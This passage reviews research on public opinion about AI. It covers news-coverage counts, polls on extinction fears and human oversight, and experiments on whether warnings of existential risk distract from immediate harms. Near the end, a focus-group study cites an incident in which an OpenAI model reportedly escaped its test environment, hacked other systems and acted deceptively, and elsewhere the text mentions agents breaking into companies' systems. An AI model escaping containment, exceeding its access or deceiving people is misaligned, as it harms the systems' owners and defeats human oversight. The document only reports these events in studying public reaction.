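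The table covers four of these categories and gives the share of each country's articles on negative effects that mentioned each one. An article could count in more than one category.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
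| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

Another category, safety failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 21.4% of the Israeli articles and 20.0% of the American ones, and less often elsewhere. It includes stories about software too weak to trust and software too powerful to control, so the total can't show which of the two criticisms is more common.

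Allaham and colleagues looked more closely at this category in the United States, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of each outlet's political leaning. Left-biased outlets concentrated on what AI lacks, such as effective guardrails, while right-biased outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, extinction and loss of control. This is the closest their data come to a partisan split between deflationary skepticism and fear of AI autonomy. But they illustrated this split with a few examples from GPT-4o's summaries and did not count how often each kind of story appeared. Right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

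Coverage differs just as much within other risk categories. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9% from left-biased ones. The right-biased outlets complained that chatbots were skewed against conservatives, while the left-biased ones reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

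An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), does count existential risk separately, and includes loss of control under that heading. It examined 42,853 articles on AI from 27 countries over the same period, of which 16,312 reported negative effects. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of those (about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the articles on AI), compared with 50.6% for societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception. Existential risk's share of negative articles was 9.1% in right-biased outlets and 6.8% in left-biased ones.

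GPT-4o did worse on this more detailed classification, with an average F1 score of 0.60. Allaham and colleagues kept only categories with a recall of at least 0.70, and for some of these the precision was just over 0.60. Anyone who knows both figures can correct a measured share:

true share ≈ measured share × precision / recall.

With a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.80, for example, 7.24% would become 5.9%. Errors of this size could easily produce a gap of 2.3 percentage points between left and right if they were more common in one group of outlets, but they could hardly make existential risk a leading subject of the news.

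This may surprise people who study stories about AI. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars thought the dominant stories were polarized between threats and miracle cures, but they had science fiction and corporate marketing in mind as well as news. Chubb and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied the scholars' impressions, not the stories themselves. A count of articles also gives each the same weight, while one frightening film or front page may leave a stronger impression than a hundred articles about job losses.

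### Four narratives, none of them deflationary

In October 2024 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues proposed a way of sorting public discussion that comes closer to the disputes among researchers. Their article appeared in the journal Nature Human Behaviour, and Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), named after one of the co-authors, summarizes the four narratives:

- **Existential risk:** future AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even human extinction.
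- **Effective accelerationism:** developers should move fast, because the benefits far outweigh minimal risks.
- **Real, immediate societal risks:** deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access matter more than speculation about the distant future.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should deal with immediate and existential risks together.

Gilardi and colleagues also found that the number of articles about AI rose sharply in 2023 and that 46% of the articles on generative AI were negative. They warned that a dominant narrative can distort research and policy, and called for independent study of the commercial and political interests behind each narrative.

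None of the four narratives covers deflationary skepticism, such as that of a writer who calls chatbots glorified autocomplete and expects the industry to collapse. The closest is the narrative about immediate risks, but a person can worry about deepfakes and still be impressed by the software that makes them. If researchers put the skeptics in that category anyway, deflationary skepticism would look like a rival to the fear of losing control, regardless of what individual writers thought. AI agents also fit poorly, since their failures can count as both immediate and existential risks.

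*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "glorified autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" and "bullshit generators" among the slogans of journalists, critics and researchers. It treats them as folk theories, informal explanations that guide how people use a technology, and classifies them without counting how often they appear. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) examines the opposite tendency, hype, and finds a significant amount of it through a close reading of how established news outlets covered ChatGPT's arrival.

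### Reddit, Bluesky and Chinese social media

The most direct evidence on how people discuss agents by name comes from Reddit. For *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) collected 865 threads posted between 1 January and 6 February 2026 in two forums about agents. People in r/moltbook mostly speculated about what agents can do, while people in r/openclaw discussed practical matters such as installing and debugging them. Shi and DiFranzo searched the comments for signs that someone was asking for or offering evidence, such as a link or the words "source" and "proof".

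In r/moltbook, 33% of popular threads contained such a sign, compared with 16% of the others. When one appeared, it took a median of 4.2 hours in popular threads and about 20 minutes in the others. In r/openclaw, the shares were 54% and 35%, and the median delay was zero for both groups. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that readers assume someone has already checked a popular claim, so a story can become accepted before anyone asks for proof.

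A simpler explanation for the delay is that popular threads stay active longer, which leaves more time for a first request for evidence to appear. A thread also needed a score of only 6 in r/moltbook, or 3 in r/openclaw, to count as popular. Shi and DiFranzo didn't record what the threads claimed, so their results apply equally to exaggerated fears of agents and exaggerated dismissals.

On Reddit more broadly, people seem to argue mostly about whether AI works. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) found that posts expressing trust and distrust coexist and that both surge when companies release new models. Competence and reliability came up more often than integrity or transparency. These categories don't show whether users who found a model unreliable merely doubted the hype or also worried about what it might do.

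Bluesky has a reputation for hostility to AI. In early 2026 its developers released Attie, a tool that uses a language model to help users design their own feeds, and it soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network. News reports attributed this to an "anti-AI" user base. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), researchers interviewed 20 users of Bluesky and the similar network Mastodon about possible uses of AI there. The researchers object to the "anti-AI" label because attitudes to technology "are rarely neat dichotomies". Someone who blocks Attie may think it useless, dangerous or merely annoying.

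Social media posts in China about AI's present and future risks are often negative. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports on 151,083 posts for which a language model could identify the writer's stance. Of the posts about long-term and existential risk, 62.2% were negative, compared with 83.0% of those about misinformation and deepfakes. The analysis found no evidence of a systematic change in stance over time.

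The word "control" can refer to different concerns about AI. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), the category for autonomy and the sense of control includes a post by someone who was "genuinely terrified" after following expert warnings about superhuman AI, and posts by people asking whether "embarrassing chats ever disappear" from a company's servers. A keyword search would count both as fear of losing control, though only the first is about AI acting on its own.

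### Have left-leaning magazines settled on "autocomplete"?

An essay in the left's dispute over AI claims that left-leaning magazines have converged on describing the technology as autocomplete. Its evidence is quotations chosen by the essayist, which show that some writers use the description but not how many do. If magazines published 1,000 articles on AI and only 5% called it autocomplete, an essayist could still quote 50 of them.

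A systematic test would start with a list of magazines chosen before anyone read them, including centrist and right-leaning titles for comparison. Researchers would collect every article about AI that these magazines published over several years, or a random sample, including articles behind paywalls. Coders who couldn't see the magazine's name would distinguish writers who call AI autocomplete from writers who quote the term to reject it. They would need a separate label for articles that explain next-token prediction without drawing a conclusion from it.

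To show that the magazines "converged", researchers would have to find that the description became more common over time and that the magazines became more alike. They would need about 290 articles from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% of articles on one side and 30% on the other, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if a few columnists wrote most of the articles, because one person's articles tend to repeat the same view.

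The coders should also record whether each article warns about what AI systems do. If most of the articles that call AI "autocomplete" also give such a warning, the magazines could have converged on that description without becoming complacent about agents.

The existing counts give the essay limited support. The examples from left-biased outlets in the six-country study emphasize what AI can't do, which fits the essay's argument. But left-biased outlets in the 27-country study reported existential risks about three-quarters as often as right-biased ones, so they weren't ignoring the subject. Both collections cover news outlets in general, not political magazines in particular, and both end in October 2024, well before the agent incidents of summer 2026.

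### From coverage to belief

Even a perfect count of articles would show only what journalists wrote. Readers may skip an article, disbelieve it or choose a newspaper because they already share its views. If readers of alarming coverage are more worried than other people, the coverage may have caused the worry, or editors may be responding to what their readers want.

Researchers sometimes assume that media coverage affects attitudes to AI without testing it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two Swiss surveys from before and after the boom and finds that acceptance of AI fell while demand for human control rose. It suggests that reports of hallucinations, biases and other failures contributed. The paper shows that coverage was extensive between the surveys, but leaves a systematic analysis of its content to future work. People had also had time to try ChatGPT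 themselves, which may have changed their views.

In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses from 815 Americans who read articles about AI. Describing the same systems in humanlike rather than plainer terms made little or no difference to readers' views on loss of control or responsibility, but articles that openly warned of catastrophe did change opinions. Each person read for only one session, so the researchers could not rule out a slower effect from years of news that describes software as thinking and deciding.

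## What opinion polls show

Most people never publish their views on AI, so pollsters have to ask for them. The answers depend on what people picture when they hear the term "AI", and many picture something quite unlike the software that critics argue about.

### What people think AI is

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and made the data public. Mishra (2026) reviewed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* About 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Asked what a chatbot does when it replies, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned.

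Most Americans would therefore learn something new from the statement that AI "only predicts text," and it might not reassure them. The statement makes AI seem less impressive to someone who imagines a mind behind the screen. But people who think of AI as a database or a script already have a reason, though a mistaken one, to expect that it won't act unexpectedly, because a database can't invent a source and a script can't do anything its author didn't write. Learning how a language model works could make them more wary of AI agents, though the survey didn't test this.

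Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. Only about half of all respondents knew that AI "hallucinations" are things the software makes up, and users did no better than people who had never tried AI.

YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,128 American citizens in the same month, and 62% nevertheless said they understood what AI is "a great deal" or "a fair amount". If both samples represent the country, at least a third of Americans (62% minus 28%) felt they understood AI but would have got Searchlight's question wrong. The two answers may be consistent, since people can know what a car is without being able to explain the engine.

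In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, according to the full results in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). So before the summer of 2026, people answering poll questions about "AI" seldom had agents in particular in mind.

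### Doubts about what AI can do

Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks. For creating software, 34% thought AI was better and 24% thought it was worse. For scientific research, 26% thought it was better and 39% worse, and for complex ethical decisions, 10% thought it was better and 58% worse.

YouGov then asked about the same tasks a decade from now, and the answers barely changed. The share who expected AI to beat professionals rose from 34% to 37% for software and from 26% to 28% for scientific research. The largest increase was nine points, for diagnosing medical conditions. These answers are the closest the polls come to measuring the belief that AI will soon stop improving, which seems more common among the public than among experts. Yet 54% of the same respondents said that AI already is more intelligent than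 people or is likely to become so "eventually". The two results are compatible if people think "eventually" is a long way off.

Polls are less informative about whether people think AI is overhyped. In mid-February YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all and that a majority thought companies were investing too much in it. People might answer this way because they expect the products to fail and the money to be lost, or because they expect the products to succeed and take their jobs.

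The second kind of complaint is common. In mid-May, CBS News (2026) asked adults which uses of AI they thought AI companies were trying to encourage. 78% said yes to "replace human workers" and 78% to "give themselves more power", compared with 71% for scientific and medical advances and 68% for making tasks easier. People who give the first two answers distrust the industry, but they don't seem to think it is selling something useless.

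### What people fear

Fear of AI acting on its own is much more common in its mild form, a loss of human oversight, than in its strong form, human extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", and 57% were very concerned, a higher share than for any other outcome on the list except deepfakes. Fewer, 45%, were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 18% were very concerned. But the oversight question is broad enough to cover a manager who lets software choose job candidates as well as an agent that escapes its supervisors.

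Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction vary enormously.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March and April 2026 | They are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
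| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the difference comes from the questions. In August 2025, the alternatives to AI included nuclear war, which 55% of respondents chose, and climate change, which 34% chose. Quinnipiac asked only whether people had some concern about something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could answer both questions honestly and be counted in the last row of the table but not in the second.

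Events may also have contributed to the results of the Politico poll, which Public First, a London firm, conducted online among 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a researcher had quit Anthropic the week before and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called on American companies to cooperate in slowing down. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks down the 63%: 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% preferred to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% preferred to continue it.

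These polls don't measure the danger itself. In *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), Josh Marshall warned against treating majority opinion as "a good proxy for reality" on extinction, but he took the poll as a sign of how deeply people dislike AI. He also saw fear of extinction and opposition to data centers as "two distinct channels" of hostility, a useful warning against treating all bad feeling about AI as one attitude.

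Only Quinnipiac's pollsters asked people whether they worried more about AI agents or human misuse. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. Because respondents had to choose, the 52% may include many who also worry a lot about agents. Since 73% of all respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival and 52% were more worried about misuse, at least 25% must have been in both groups. The question also had no clear option for people worried about accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

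Most people worry about AI autonomy when pollsters ask about it separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, too, more people wanted companies to slow down (47%) than to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety (30%).

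In a poll published in October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could call several goals important without choosing between them, so the figure is better evidence that hardly anyone opposes human control than that most people think it will soon be lost. One respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

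These polls cover only Americans. The two Swiss surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release also found a growing demand for human control, but they were conducted too early to measure opinions about agents.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

The share of people who said that AI is moving too fast was about the same before and after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. It was 63% in Pew's February survey and 64% in the AP-NORC poll in October.

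The two figures are less alike than they look, because Pew let people say they weren't sure.

| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly / too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly / too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | No share reported |

AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for undecided people. If Pew had made its undecided respondents choose, and they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, the share saying "too quickly" would have been 63 / 84, or 75%, and the October figure would look like a fall of 11 points. If they had all said "about right", the share would have stayed at 63% and the October figure would look like a rise of one point. If they had all said "too quickly", it would look like a fall of 15 points.

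Poll results also differed well before the summer. In a January Fox News poll, 59% said "too quickly", according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% did, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Opinion may have shifted in those four months, but pollsters also recruit respondents in different ways. YouGov, for instance, surveys volunteers from its own panel and weights their answers to match the population. Given the 12-point gap between these two polls, a one-point difference between Pew and AP-NORC can't show how opinion changed over the summer.

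Repeating one pollster's question gives a better comparison. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such series are rare for AI, and only one of those available here spans the summer. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the share was 53%. The incidents therefore don't seem to have changed how people expect AI to affect their daily lives. Quinnipiac asked a separate question in September about whether agents might escape control, but there is no earlier figure for comparison.

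In YouGov's polls, which stop in the spring of 2026, the share of people concerned that AI would end the human race was 36% in late 2024 (as reported by MarketingProfs), 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in the spring of 2026. The margin of error is about 3.8 points for a single survey of this size and about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2) for the difference between two. The nine-point rise over the whole period is too large to be chance, but the two-point rise at the end could easily be. Concern about extinction was therefore growing before any AI agent made headlines by breaking into a company.

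Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half were worried, as were 48% of people who use AI every day, so regular use isn't making the worry go away. But nearly two years passed between the two surveys, and the summer's incidents are only one of many things that could have made people angry.

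Even two perfectly comparable polls might miss a real effect. Someone who already thought in February that AI was moving too fast would be counted the same way in October, even if they had become more alarmed. To detect that change, pollsters would have to ask how strongly people hold the view, or go back to the same people and ask what they now think an agent might do.

### Do the same people hold both views?

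Suppose 60% of Americans think AI is overhyped and 60% think it is dangerous. It would be tempting to conclude that most Americans hold both criticisms, but the true share could be as low as 20%. If a is the share who hold one view and b the share who hold the other, the share who hold both lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

The lower limit follows the same arithmetic as the minimum overlaps in Field's survey of experts.

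These pollsters don't appear to have asked the same people both whether AI is overhyped and whether it is dangerous. Several did ask the same people about another kind of doubt and some kind of danger, and the formula gives limits for each pair.

| Poll | Doubt | Worry | Share holding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival | 47% to 73% |
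| YouGov, March and April 2026 | 45% have little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information | 80% are concerned about declining human oversight | 25% to 45% |
| YouGov, March and April 2026 | 38% feel skeptical about advances in AI | 80% are concerned about declining human oversight | 18% to 38% |
| YouGov, March and April 2026 | 27% think AI is unlikely to become more intelligent than people | 45% are concerned that AI will end the human race | 0% to 27% |
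| Politico, September 2026 | 26% think leaders' warnings of extinction are marketing | 63% see at least a moderate risk of extinction | 0% to 26% |

At least a quarter of Americans, give or take a few percentage points of sampling error, both distrust what AI tells them and worry about losing oversight of it. Nearly half distrust the people who run AI companies but share at least some of the fears those people have expressed. Both combinations are ordinary and sensible, and they resemble the position of critics like Marcus, who worry about AI partly because it is unreliable.

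The doubts in the last two rows are closer to deflationary skepticism, but the totals don't show how many people hold them while also seeing AI as a risk. The Politico poll is the most frustrating case, because Public First asked the same 2,064 people about the risk and about the motives of those who warn of it. About half said that AI leaders sincerely believe their warnings. If the 26% who called the warnings marketing were as likely as everyone else to see a risk, about 16% of Americans would hold both views (0.63 × 0.26). If they had all dismissed the risk, the share would be zero. Cross-tabulating the two answers would show the actual share among respondents.

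In the published figures, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders warning about it were sincere, so roughly 13% or more must have seen a risk without calling the leaders sincere. Landymore described those who doubt the leaders' sincerity as "a loud minority". The figures support "minority", but a poll can't measure how vocal they are, and some of them may be as frightened as everyone else.

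The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but didn't name AI.

Given only the separate totals, that last share could have been anywhere from 21% to 27%. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 25% (0.27 × 0.94), which is what Jain found. Voters who expected AI to end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. "Don't care" is harsh, since a person can fear extinction someday and still vote on the price of food. But the result suggests that many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely have based few other opinions or decisions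 on that belief, and the same may be true of those who say the warnings are marketing.

Comparing groups can mislead in the same way as comparing totals. In YouGov's spring survey, women were more likely than men to feel skeptical about advances in AI (42% against 33%) and to feel scared (27% against 19%). This could be because doubt and fear tend to occur in the same person, but it could also be that no woman in the survey felt both, since 42% and 27% add up to only 69%.

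Marshall had noticed the reflexive "I don't buy it" mostly among critics on the left. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that they felt skeptical, by 45% to 30%. But in the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Harris voters were also more likely to favor a pause (58% against 44%). If "I don't buy it" means seeing little or no risk of extinction, at most 30% of Harris voters could have agreed.

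## Experiments on how warnings about AI affect people

Experiments can show whether hearing one criticism of AI changes how someone responds to the other, because researchers decide at random who receives which message. If the groups then answer differently, the message is the most likely reason. Polls can show that many people distrust AI and many fear it, but they can't show whether one criticism affects responses to the other. Most of the relevant experiments test a related question, whether warnings of extinction make people care less about the harms AI does now.

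### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the 2023 open letters believed that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this distraction hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All of them came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice.

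Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts. One set presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another described its immediate harms to society, and the third described its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. All the headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

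Participants then rated various harms. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this measure, which they called capability, mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, they asked separately about the harm's likelihood over the next ten years and the size of its impact if it occurred. Study 3 used all three measures.

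The table gives the difference that the existential headlines made, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
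| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upward because they were testing many hypotheses. Study 2 alone had 27, so even if the headlines had no effect, one or two unadjusted P values would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

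The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Nearly all the other ratings rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. The exception was the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the threshold. Study 3, which had more participants, did not replicate this result.

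The drop may not be a fluke. The unadjusted P values imply a standard error of about 0.15 points or a little less in each study. Averaging the two results, weighted by precision, gives a fall of between 0.15 and 0.2 points in the impact of immediate harms, which is borderline statistically significant. The same calculation for likelihood gives a rise of about 0.2 points. The headlines may therefore have made immediate harms seem slightly more likely and slightly less serious. The two studies also differ on impact by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen harm of each type while those in Study 3 rated them all.

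The impact scale is also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks and benefits. If they took the question literally, they thought human extinction would matter about as much as biased software. Someone who has just read about extinction might rate biased software lower by comparison without caring any less about it.

The experiments rule out a large short-term distraction effect on individual opinion, though a small one remains possible. Participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

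### Money and political attention

Many critics who complain of distraction are thinking of institutions, which these experiments did not study. An article in Undark argued that "in practice, money and attention are finite," so putting speculative risks first leaves less of both for other problems. A reader can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and a legislature has limited time for hearings. Hoes made a limited claim in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

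Participants also read the headlines once and answered straight away. Years of similar headlines might have a different effect. Because the comparison group read nothing, some of the measured effect may come from reading anything about AI rather than about extinction specifically.

A participant in an AI safety course ran a much smaller survey, of 82 people, and got results similar to Hoes and Gilardi's. Some respondents answered questions about AI safety first, and others began with AI bias. Those who began with safety were no less concerned about bias, and they supported policies against it more strongly. People who worried about one subject also tended to worry about the other, although the correlation was only 0.28.

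With about 40 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate distraction effect. The increase in policy support is not very convincing either. The survey compared three attitudes in each direction, and if those six comparisons are independent, there is roughly a one-in-four chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would look significant even if there were no real effects.

The survey's author also argued that attention to either kind of risk can help both causes politically. Some members of the European Parliament were skeptical of the 2023 pause letter's fears about extinction but responded with their own version, which may have sped up the European Union's AI Act. A reader objected that the two causes sometimes need opposite policies. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few companies might slow a dangerous race between developers but would concentrate power in those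 companies. Both points are about how legislators respond to public concern, which a survey of 82 or 10,800 people can't settle.

### Which warnings make people want to act

Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to get people to act, even if they don't crowd out other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

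Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They took these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

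Trippenbach and colleagues have a professional interest in the answer. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to help campaigners build public pressure for AI regulation. They do regard human extinction as a real possibility, and they hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce that risk.

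Their method can show only which messages people prefer to others. Suppose a message about jobs made 10% more people sign a petition and a message about extinction made 5% more sign. The extinction message would still lose every comparison, even though it worked. The test also measured what people said would move them, and the focus groups are a reason to treat those answers with caution. People cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely linked the threat with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

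With only three messages per theme, one weak message can greatly lower the average. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme would have scored zero without it, meaning that people chose its other messages as best and worst about equally often. The ranking also doesn't clearly separate present harms from future ones. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than those about inequality and mental health.

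In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, messages about existential risk increased support for regulating AI. A fearful message raised people's estimates of the danger most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. This is compatible with Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, since a message about existential risk can have some effect but less than one about jobs. It also fits The Argument's finding that most voters who think AI will probably end humanity don't name AI as a top political issue.

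None of the six themes covers an AI agent that does something nobody asked for. Such a message could be as concrete as one about jobs, especially if it described a real event. The consultancy Engagious tried this in the summer of 2026, in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who rated a script as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed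 like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

This is suggestive, because someone who distrusts AI companies and regards their executives' warnings as marketing can still accept a description of what an agent did. But the two rounds involved different people, and the consultants had also changed other parts of the script. They replaced a complaint that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the incident. Engagious also found in July that participants supported specific rules, such as a required "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they may not have needed to be persuaded of the danger first.

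### Describing the same AI as a person or a machine

A skeptic who calls a chatbot autocomplete is both describing it in mechanical terms and belittling it. Several experiments have tested the effect of mechanical description by describing the same system to people in either mechanical or humanlike terms. Such experiments are still fairly rare, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that few of the studies it reviewed directly varied the description, which makes the effect of humanlike language hard to estimate.

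Hou and colleagues ran the best test of whether such language makes people more afraid, and their main result was that it made little or no difference. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that online shops and video sites use. In one version of the articles, nobody fully understands how these systems "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

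Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect:

Bayes factor = P(data | effect) / P(data | no effect).

A large value favors an effect, a value near zero favors no effect, and a value near 1 means that the data don't favor either. For both kinds of system combined, the evidence favored no effect on fears that people will lose control of AI. For language models alone, the result was inconclusive. Language models are the more relevant case for AI agents, so the experiment leaves open whether mechanical language makes agents seem less threatening.

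A separate group of 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37), but the result for fears of losing control was again inconclusive. One reason may be that participants answered different questions about control before and after reading, which makes it hard to separate changes in their views from differences between the questions. The result on safety testing has the same weakness.

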